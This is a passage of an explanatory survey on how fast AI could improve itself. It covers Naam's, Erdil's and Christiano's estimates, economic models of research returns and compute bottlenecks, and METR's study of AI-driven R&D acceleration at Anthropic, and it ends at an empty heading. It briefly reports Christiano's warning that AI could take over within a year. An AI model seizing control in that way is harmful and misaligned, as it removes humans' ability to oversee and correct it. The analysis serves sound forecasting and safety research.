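Some sceptics of a fast takeoff still expect rapid progress in the near term. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) predicts a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants make research easier, but doubts that self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff.

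### Naam's calculation

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He made the estimate, based on the best current data, in a guest post on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, and eventually to improve itself without human help, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

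Two of his main inputs come from OpenAI. In September OpenAI (2026) reported that its median researcher had used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* says the typical research employee's AI use has increased 124-fold since December. In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam writes that researchers used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

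If experiments grow as some power x of the tokens used, then 124^x = 1.6, which gives

x = ln(1.6) / ln(124) ≈ 0.1.

With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input.

Naam calls his five-to-ten estimate a tentative calibration. Combining this exponent with Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, the returns to software research, gives a similar figure, though Naam may have reached his differently. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, so that the same chips can do twice as much AI work. With an exponent of 0.1, useful research rises by only a tenth of a doubling. At central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, that extra research produces 0.12 to 0.19 of a further doubling in efficiency. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling leads to at least one more, so it is about five to eight times too weak.

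The weakest assumption is that the growth in tokens measures the growth in research effort. Researchers were doing nearly all the work themselves in December, so the 124-fold rise in their use of agents started from very little. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent gets as much done in a day as a person, total research labour had grown roughly 4.1-fold. Using 4.1 instead of 124 raises the exponent to about 0.33, and the loop is then only about 1.6 to 2.5 times too weak. If an agent gets less done in a day than a person, labour grew by less and the shortfall shrinks further.

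Counting experiments has problems too. Agents may help researchers choose better experiments, which the count would miss. But OpenAI says the rise in experiments coincided with both more computing power and wider use of its coding agent, so agents may not have caused all of it. Naam's range could therefore be too high or too low, and small changes to what counts as an input change it a lot.

Naam's other evidence concerns reliability. Between January and July, OpenAI's models could complete research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about fifteen minutes or less. Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks in the evaluator METR's coding benchmark. Naam updated the comparison in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and found about sixteen minutes for OpenAI's models, after adjusting for flawed tasks, and nine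 for Google's.

However, an 80% threshold can hide a lot of improvement. In OpenAI's November report, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An AI that fails more than half of these tasks still needs supervision, but the gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has barely advanced at real research.

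Naam's October post also challenges the idea that millions of AI copies would make up for diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam reads the clearest experiments on large teams of agents as showing logarithmic returns or worse. If research output grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, going from 20 million to 40 million would add only about 4%. Progress would then slow down unless each doubling of software efficiency needed less than 4% more research than the last.

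Naam admits that the experiments are few and imperfect. A striking case also points the other way, since OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the extra ones contributed.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending. AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

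### Erdil's estimate

In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's 20% is the chance of an explosion by the end of 2028, about two years away. It is not an estimate of how likely a takeoff is to be fast once AI can do all the research. Erdil could think an explosion in the 2030s fairly likely and still give the same figure.

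Erdil's estimate is also high for someone on the sceptical side. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that something most people would regard as a fast takeoff will happen very soon. The AI Futures Project's forecasters still disagree with him, because they give a 35–65% chance that all white-collar work will be automated by an earlier deadline than his.

### Christiano from 2014 to 2026

Tomasik's essay quotes an early statement by Paul Christiano, who called it unlikely that there would be "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments in AI that catapult it to superhuman levels". Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where he measured takeoff by the growth of world output.

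His main argument resembles Hanson's. When something is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and most progress is gradual in fields that get a lot of money and effort. New technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In an important field, investors notice them well before they overtake the old ones, so outsiders can see the change coming.

A critic replied in an online exchange that this depends on how broadly one defines the field. Many people were working on balloons and airships when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but few were working on aeroplanes. A small group might likewise make the decisive advance in a branch of AI that everyone else had neglected. Christiano agreed that this happens, but thought it accounted for a small part of technological progress.

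In the same exchange, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test, close to the one in three that Alexander reports. He gave perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky imagines.

By November 2026, Christiano was warning of very rapid progress very soon. He gave three public lectures and an interview to Patel that month. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The summary gives no probability for either the rapid progress or the takeover.

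Much of this is consistent with what he said before. His early statement was about developments that are rapid, discontinuous and unanticipated all at once, while progress that follows a steep but visible trend is only rapid. He had also told his critic that he was predicting fairly continuous improvement in AI, not that AI was safe or that its risks would emerge gradually.

The order of events is harder to reconcile with his earlier view. In the gradual takeoff he considered more likely, the world economy doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. At the recent rate of around 3% a year, it would grow only about 13% in four years. If AI soon doubled world output within a year, that would be a fast takeoff by his test, and he had given that outcome a probability of about 30%. AI could also take over without output doubling at all, and the test would then miss the event that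 now worries him most. He could therefore still believe that progress is continuous but no longer expect years of warning from the economy.

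## Estimates from models of AI research

Hanson, Christiano and Erdil reached their figures by judgement. Other researchers have tried to calculate an answer with the equations economists use to study technological progress. The results of their models all depend on a disputed question, which is whether the gains from the extra research done by AI will outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the simplest models, the answer depends only on whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

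### Why the threshold is 1

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. The one that Chan and colleagues use has the same form:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A is the level of AI software, which here means how much research a given stock of chips can do when running it. The constant δ depends on the units. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work.

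Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, g:

g = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same, and every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress slows down. Full automation changes this, because better software now means more research. If a company has a fixed stock of chips C, and AI does all the research, then E = C × A, and so

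g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Only A changes in this equation. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Researchers can estimate r before AI has automated anything. If people do the research, and both effort and software grow at steady rates, the benefit of the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. That means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, or

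r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort.

If the number of researchers doubles every 24 months and software efficiency doubles every 16, r is 1.5.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that A in such models usually measures efficiency, so the supply of AI labour explodes through ever more copies of an equally clever AI. Since companies could also use the research to make AI cleverer, Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound. He adds that many other forms of the equation would fit the same general idea.

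### How Eth and Davidson estimated r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AIs that write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and software would become infinitely good after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

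Their best empirical evidence comes from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It made rougher estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

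Eth and Davidson add an estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate, since most programmers never try to invent better algorithms.

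These figures mostly describe efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that also counting AI's improvement at existing tasks and its ability to learn new ones could double r, and that counting techniques applied after a model's main training could double it again. They put r at about 1 to 4, then lower this to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

The final range leaves the question open, although Eth and Davidson judge an explosion "at least decently likely" if human choices don't prevent it. Their calculations show that progress can be fast even when r is too low for it to accelerate. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. They think that may be similar to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together, and it would start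 from AI that can already do all AI research. With the same first doubling and r at 3, the next three doublings would take 19 days, 12 days and fewer than 8 days.

### Forethought's simulation

Turning r into a probability also requires estimates of how fast progress is when AI takes over and how much improvement is possible. Davidson and Thomas Houlden combine these in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the source of the 60% estimate for a fast software loop. Their scenario begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. From then on the company gets no more chips, and nobody stops the work for safety tests or legal review.

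Davidson and Houlden first estimated the **initial speed-up**, which is how much faster software improves as soon as the AIs take over. In a survey of five AI researchers, the average answer was equivalent to a speed-up of about 10 times. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the total came to 28. Other methods gave results between 5 and 21, except for one estimate of 417 for a much more capable AI. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easier improvements.

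The estimate of **r** starts at 1.4, Epoch's figure for image recognition, and is adjusted five times. It doubles to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then rises to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. It then falls to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware are lost, and to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030.

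The **distance to the limits of software** is the most speculative input. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 computing operations. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28, so matching human learning would make training ten thousand times more efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six powers of ten. They add another four to ten because brains are unlikely to be the best possible learners; for instance, people don't live long enough to learn from as much data as their brains could use. They treat the total of 6 to 16 powers of ten as 6 to 16 years of progress, since AI training has recently gained about one power of ten a year from better software and more hardware combined.

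The last input, p, measures the value of more AIs working in parallel. If p is 0.3, doubling their number raises the speed of progress by only 23%.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress before the limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Value of parallel work, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

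A computer then draws a value for each input at random from these ranges and follows the software through one doubling after another. It lowers r by the same amount at each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. After many such runs, the share in which progress is fast enough becomes the estimated probability. The results, rounded as Davidson and Houlden recommend, are:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
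|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year's worth" here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of that progress and hardware for the other half. With hardware fixed, all progress must come from software, so software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of AI progress in one year.

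A simplified example shows how much depends on r. Three years of progress is about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better software. That is ten doublings. Suppose the initial speed-up is exactly six. If r is 1, the speed never changes, and the ten doublings take 0.1 year each, or one year altogether. If there is also no penalty for parallel work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. For r = 1.2 this factor is 0.89, and the total is

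0.1 × (1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + … + 0.89⁹) ≈ 0.6 year.

For r = 0.7, the factor is 1.35, and the same progress takes about five years instead of seven months. This change in r is modest and well within the range of the estimates.

Unlike this example, the simulation includes a penalty for parallel work, which makes the speed change less from one doubling to the next. It also counts 24 doublings over the same stretch, because it treats gains in ability as extra labour. With p at 0.3 and r held constant, the progress takes about 0.7 years when r is 1.2 and 3.3 years when r is 0.7, which is a smaller gap than in the example but still a large one.

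Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump in the speed of AI progress, so it should not be read as the chance that progress keeps accelerating by itself. The median initial speed-up of eight would bring four years of progress in the first year even without further acceleration. With the median r of 1.2, acceleration ends after less than two years' worth of progress, when r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit.

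Ten years of progress in one year is harder to reach, because the initial jump is rarely enough. The limits must also be more than ten years of progress away, which is true in 60% of draws, and r starts above 1 in 58%. Both are true in about 35%. The estimated probability is lower, at 18% before rounding, because progress slows as it nears the limits.

Which of these counts as a fast takeoff depends on how much better than people the AI has to be. ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text. Forethought expects that a similar advance from AI as good as top experts would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields. If "far beyond human" requires more than that, the 20% is the relevant figure. Both figures apply only after full automation, and Davidson and Houlden say they don't have much confidence in the exact numbers.

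### Tadepalli's two conditions

In a model with a single r, a large enough number of mediocre researchers can equal a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

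An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips more thinly across them. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

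The efficiency return is close to the r of earlier models. Tadepalli estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. In the continuous growth rates that economists use, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI completes half the time. They doubled about every 131 days from 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how working time is divided between short and long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of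 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate of 3.45 depends heavily on how far other tasks can make up for a slow one. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks at unlimited speed, and people move to the remaining 10%. If no task can make up for another, research runs at most ten times faster, as in the hundred-day project with ten days of human work. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, the limit is about 370 times. His estimate of how working time is divided is also fragile, because only 15 of the 96 tasks behind it took people more than four hours. Using the most pessimistic value for either assumption lowers the capability return to about 1.4. Using both lowers it to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

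Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws. In 37%, AI became capable enough quickly, but its efficiency improved too slowly. The reverse happened in 7%, and both returns fell short in the other 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion. It also measures something different from Forethought's 60%. Tadepalli counts any lasting acceleration, however slowly it begins, while Davidson and Houlden count three years of progress within one year, even if progress is already slowing. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, so research is never fully automated. An AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task.

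The model's biggest omission is the computing power needed to train new models and test ideas. Tadepalli includes only the chips that run AI researchers. A shortage of chips for either training or testing could stop an explosion in the 49% of draws where his two conditions hold.

### Would a shortage of experiments stop the loop?

Chan and colleagues left open whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion. That depends on how well reasoning can substitute for experiments. Careful reasoning can show that an experiment isn't worth running or that a small one is enough, but it may reduce the need for computing power only up to a point.

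The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily computing power and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, one can readily replace the other, and the condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, a shortage of one eventually makes more of the other useless, and explosive growth requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find a negative β fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

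They tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all computing power used for research, σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they counted only the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

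The same data led to opposite conclusions about whether computing power can replace researchers because the price of computing power fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies were spending a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the relevant input is computing power in general, that share grew as the input became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace researchers. If the relevant input is frontier-sized experiments, the share grew as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

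The data cannot show which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also determines the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on such experiments "could be badly wrong". The more optimistic estimate is also uncertain, because calculating computing prices another way lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

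A value slightly below 1 might not matter much in practice, though. The further the value falls below 1, the lower the maximum speed of software progress that unlimited AI labour could reach with today's chips. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same value, and labour and computing power had equal weight, software progress could never run more than about five or six times faster than today. That would be slightly too slow to fit three years of AI progress into one, which requires software to improve six times as fast. At 0.83 the maximum is 32 times, and at 0.89 it is roughly 300.

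In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responds to Epoch by arguing that studies of factories are a poor guide to AI research. They usually cover only about a twofold change in workers per machine, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments.

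A sceptic can object that the useful experiments are the largest ones, which grow along with the models. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power for ten years. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than before, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress could continue without more chips, because the computing power companies had for smaller experiments grew greatly each year.

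There is also some direct evidence that small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known method will perform at larger scale is easier than discovering which new methods will work at that scale.

After weighing these points, Davidson thought σ was most likely between 0.83 and 1, so that a shortage of computing power would matter little at first but could slow the later stages. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective training computing power would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. That is about five years of progress at recent rates, so his estimate fits between Forethought's figures for three years and for ten. However, Davidson and Houlden set σ at exactly 1 in their simulation, a value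 Davidson had called likely a bit too high. This rules out any maximum speed short of the limits of software itself. Their 60% estimate could still hold if σ were 0.83, but not if it were 0.7.

### The time it takes to train a model

Long training runs could slow the loop too. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain to make a better model.

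Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves each time the pace of software progress doubles. The chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at 57%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 18% to 19%. But the test sets no minimum training time, and Ord doubts that any company could keep shortening training indefinitely. He expects every important step to have some minimum duration. Once those minimums were reached, growth would settle at a high but steady rate until it approached the limits of the technology.

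A fast takeoff could still happen if each generation took a fixed three months, as in the earlier example. For three years of progress in one, each of the four generations would have to increase effective computing power about 5.6-fold, which is only nine months of progress at recent rates. For ten years of progress in one, each generation would have to increase it more than 300-fold, which is two and a half years of progress. Slow training is therefore a much better argument against the most extreme explosions than against three years of progress in one, to which Forethought gives a 60% probability.

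### How much the choice of inputs matters

Estimates from models like these can look like measurements even when they depend on judgement. Davidson and Houlden centre their range for r on 1.2 and set its ends at a third of that and three times that, which gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1. Without any new evidence about AI, they could have left out the adjustment for improving capabilities, which would have lowered the centre to about 0.6 and the chance to 27%. Or they could have left out only their final cut for worsening returns, which would have raised the centre to 1.7 and the chance to 74%.

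In one of their variants, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation, instead of all at once. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes. They attribute the increase mainly to the inputs, because starting the simulation earlier led them to use a higher r and to place the limits further away.

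Tadepalli's efficiency return is just as sensitive. He combined four estimates of how fast efficiency improves, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running publicly available models. Another counts only gains that don't depend on a model's size, and is at least ten times lower than the rest. If all four had equal weight, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.92. If he counted computing power for experiments as a research input along with staff, it would be 0.80. His central estimate is close to the threshold, so about half the draws fall on each side of it, giving his 49%.

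In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop can sustain itself now, while people still do much of the work. Answering this requires fewer guesses about the future. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their model, the loop sustains itself only if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers suggest about 9%, although the effect has been growing. By this measure the loop is too weak by a factor of about 1.7, a much smaller shortfall than the factor of five to ten that Naam calculated.

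This is consistent with Forethought's 60%, which applies to what would happen after full automation. A feedback loop can be too weak to cause an explosion while people still do part of the work, and become strong enough once AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other valuable work. There could then be an explosion in the research measures without a fast takeoff in the broader sense.

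Better data would narrow these estimates more than further simulation would. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. When his simulation runs are ranked by efficiency progress, an explosion happens in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. AI companies could measure this rate by recording how much computing power their newest and older models need to reach the same score. Cunningham and colleagues also list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the most useful missing figures, along with how research budgets divide between staff, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

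But Tadepalli's 45% comes from a model without experiments, so it cannot show whether measuring efficiency would be more useful than measuring how much research depends on computing power. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate that dependence. A company could run one by giving comparable research teams different computing budgets and comparing their progress. The existing evidence is mostly opinion. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden used that guess to support their initial speed-up, even though their scenario reduces computing power per researcher at least thirtyfold.

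## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the models above describe what would happen once AI takes over the research. Until recently, almost all the evidence on whether AI is already speeding up that research came from the AI companies' own statements. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published a study it had carried out inside Anthropic, and several forecasters moved their dates forward within days.

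### METR's study at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Four METR researchers, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, studying test scores, training records, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They disagreed among themselves, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

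The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for its unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

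The steeper trend also depends on a handful of recent models. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay, who redrew METR's graph, suspects a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but a jump plus a steeper trend fits the points quite well. If this is right, part of the past year's gain won't recur.

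The pace of progress can also nearly double without AI doing much of the research, as it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April of that year, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. METR's comparison period begins just before that date, so the new acceleration comes on top of most of the earlier one.

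### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get the extra speed by increasing its training compute faster than before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* considers other obvious explanations, such as a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI mostly assists human researchers and cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

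Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

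METR has good reason to distrust self-reports. In its early-2025 trial with open-source developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that tasks took 18% less time for developers who came back for a second trial and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result rules out zero effect. The true gain may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may be the ones AI helps most. The trial also found that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

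The 80% therefore depends heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even people who saw that material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

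Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up the research, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster too. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

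Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the acceleration. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly double the earlier pace, by which point it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of 2, while one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's main estimate is more credible because it was willing to contradict its host on this point.

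METR is not fully independent, though. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and offered a job to one team member, who declined. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, METR gets access only when companies choose to grant it.

### From a doubled pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

The AI Futures Project used METR's two main figures to estimate the AI-attributable speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI is helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7. One simple way to get close to that is to give AI 80% of the doubling in proportional terms:

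2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

The same calculation gives about 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and about 2.4 for its high figure of 3. This range doesn't allow for any error in the 80%. For the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models, the result is 1.3.

Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain from AI as one that leaves the company as well off as if it had no AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. Such a gain would speed up progress less than fourfold, because employees would still share the same chips for their experiments, and some of the progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not make larger.

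Suppose, as Davidson and Houlden do, that software and hardware each account for half of AI progress. Suppose also that software research depends equally on staff and computing power, so that its speed grows with the square root of staff productivity. If staff become 1.7 times as productive, software improves √1.7 ≈ 1.3 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole runs at

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.15 times its old pace.

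For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would require staff to be 2.4² ≈ 5.8 times as productive. Under these assumptions, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees report would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. But if the speed of software research grew with productivity to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same gain would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

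The AI Futures Project had not expected a speed-up near 1.7 so soon. Its forecasters had published results from their own model less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive version, by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

When a result had such a low prior probability, the measurement may be wrong. In 100 cases where the old model is right, the speed-up would really have reached 1.7 in only four. If a study like METR's detected it in 80% of those four and wrongly reported it in 10% of the other 96, it would report it about 13 times and be right about three of those times. With those error rates, someone who trusted the old model completely should have remained doubtful after reading METR's study. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong and looked for the reasons, but reached no firm conclusion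 about them.

They had some grounds for distrusting the model before METR published anything. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier, and was surprised that so many people were surprised. However, METR's figures also rely on Anthropic's data, so the two are not independent.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

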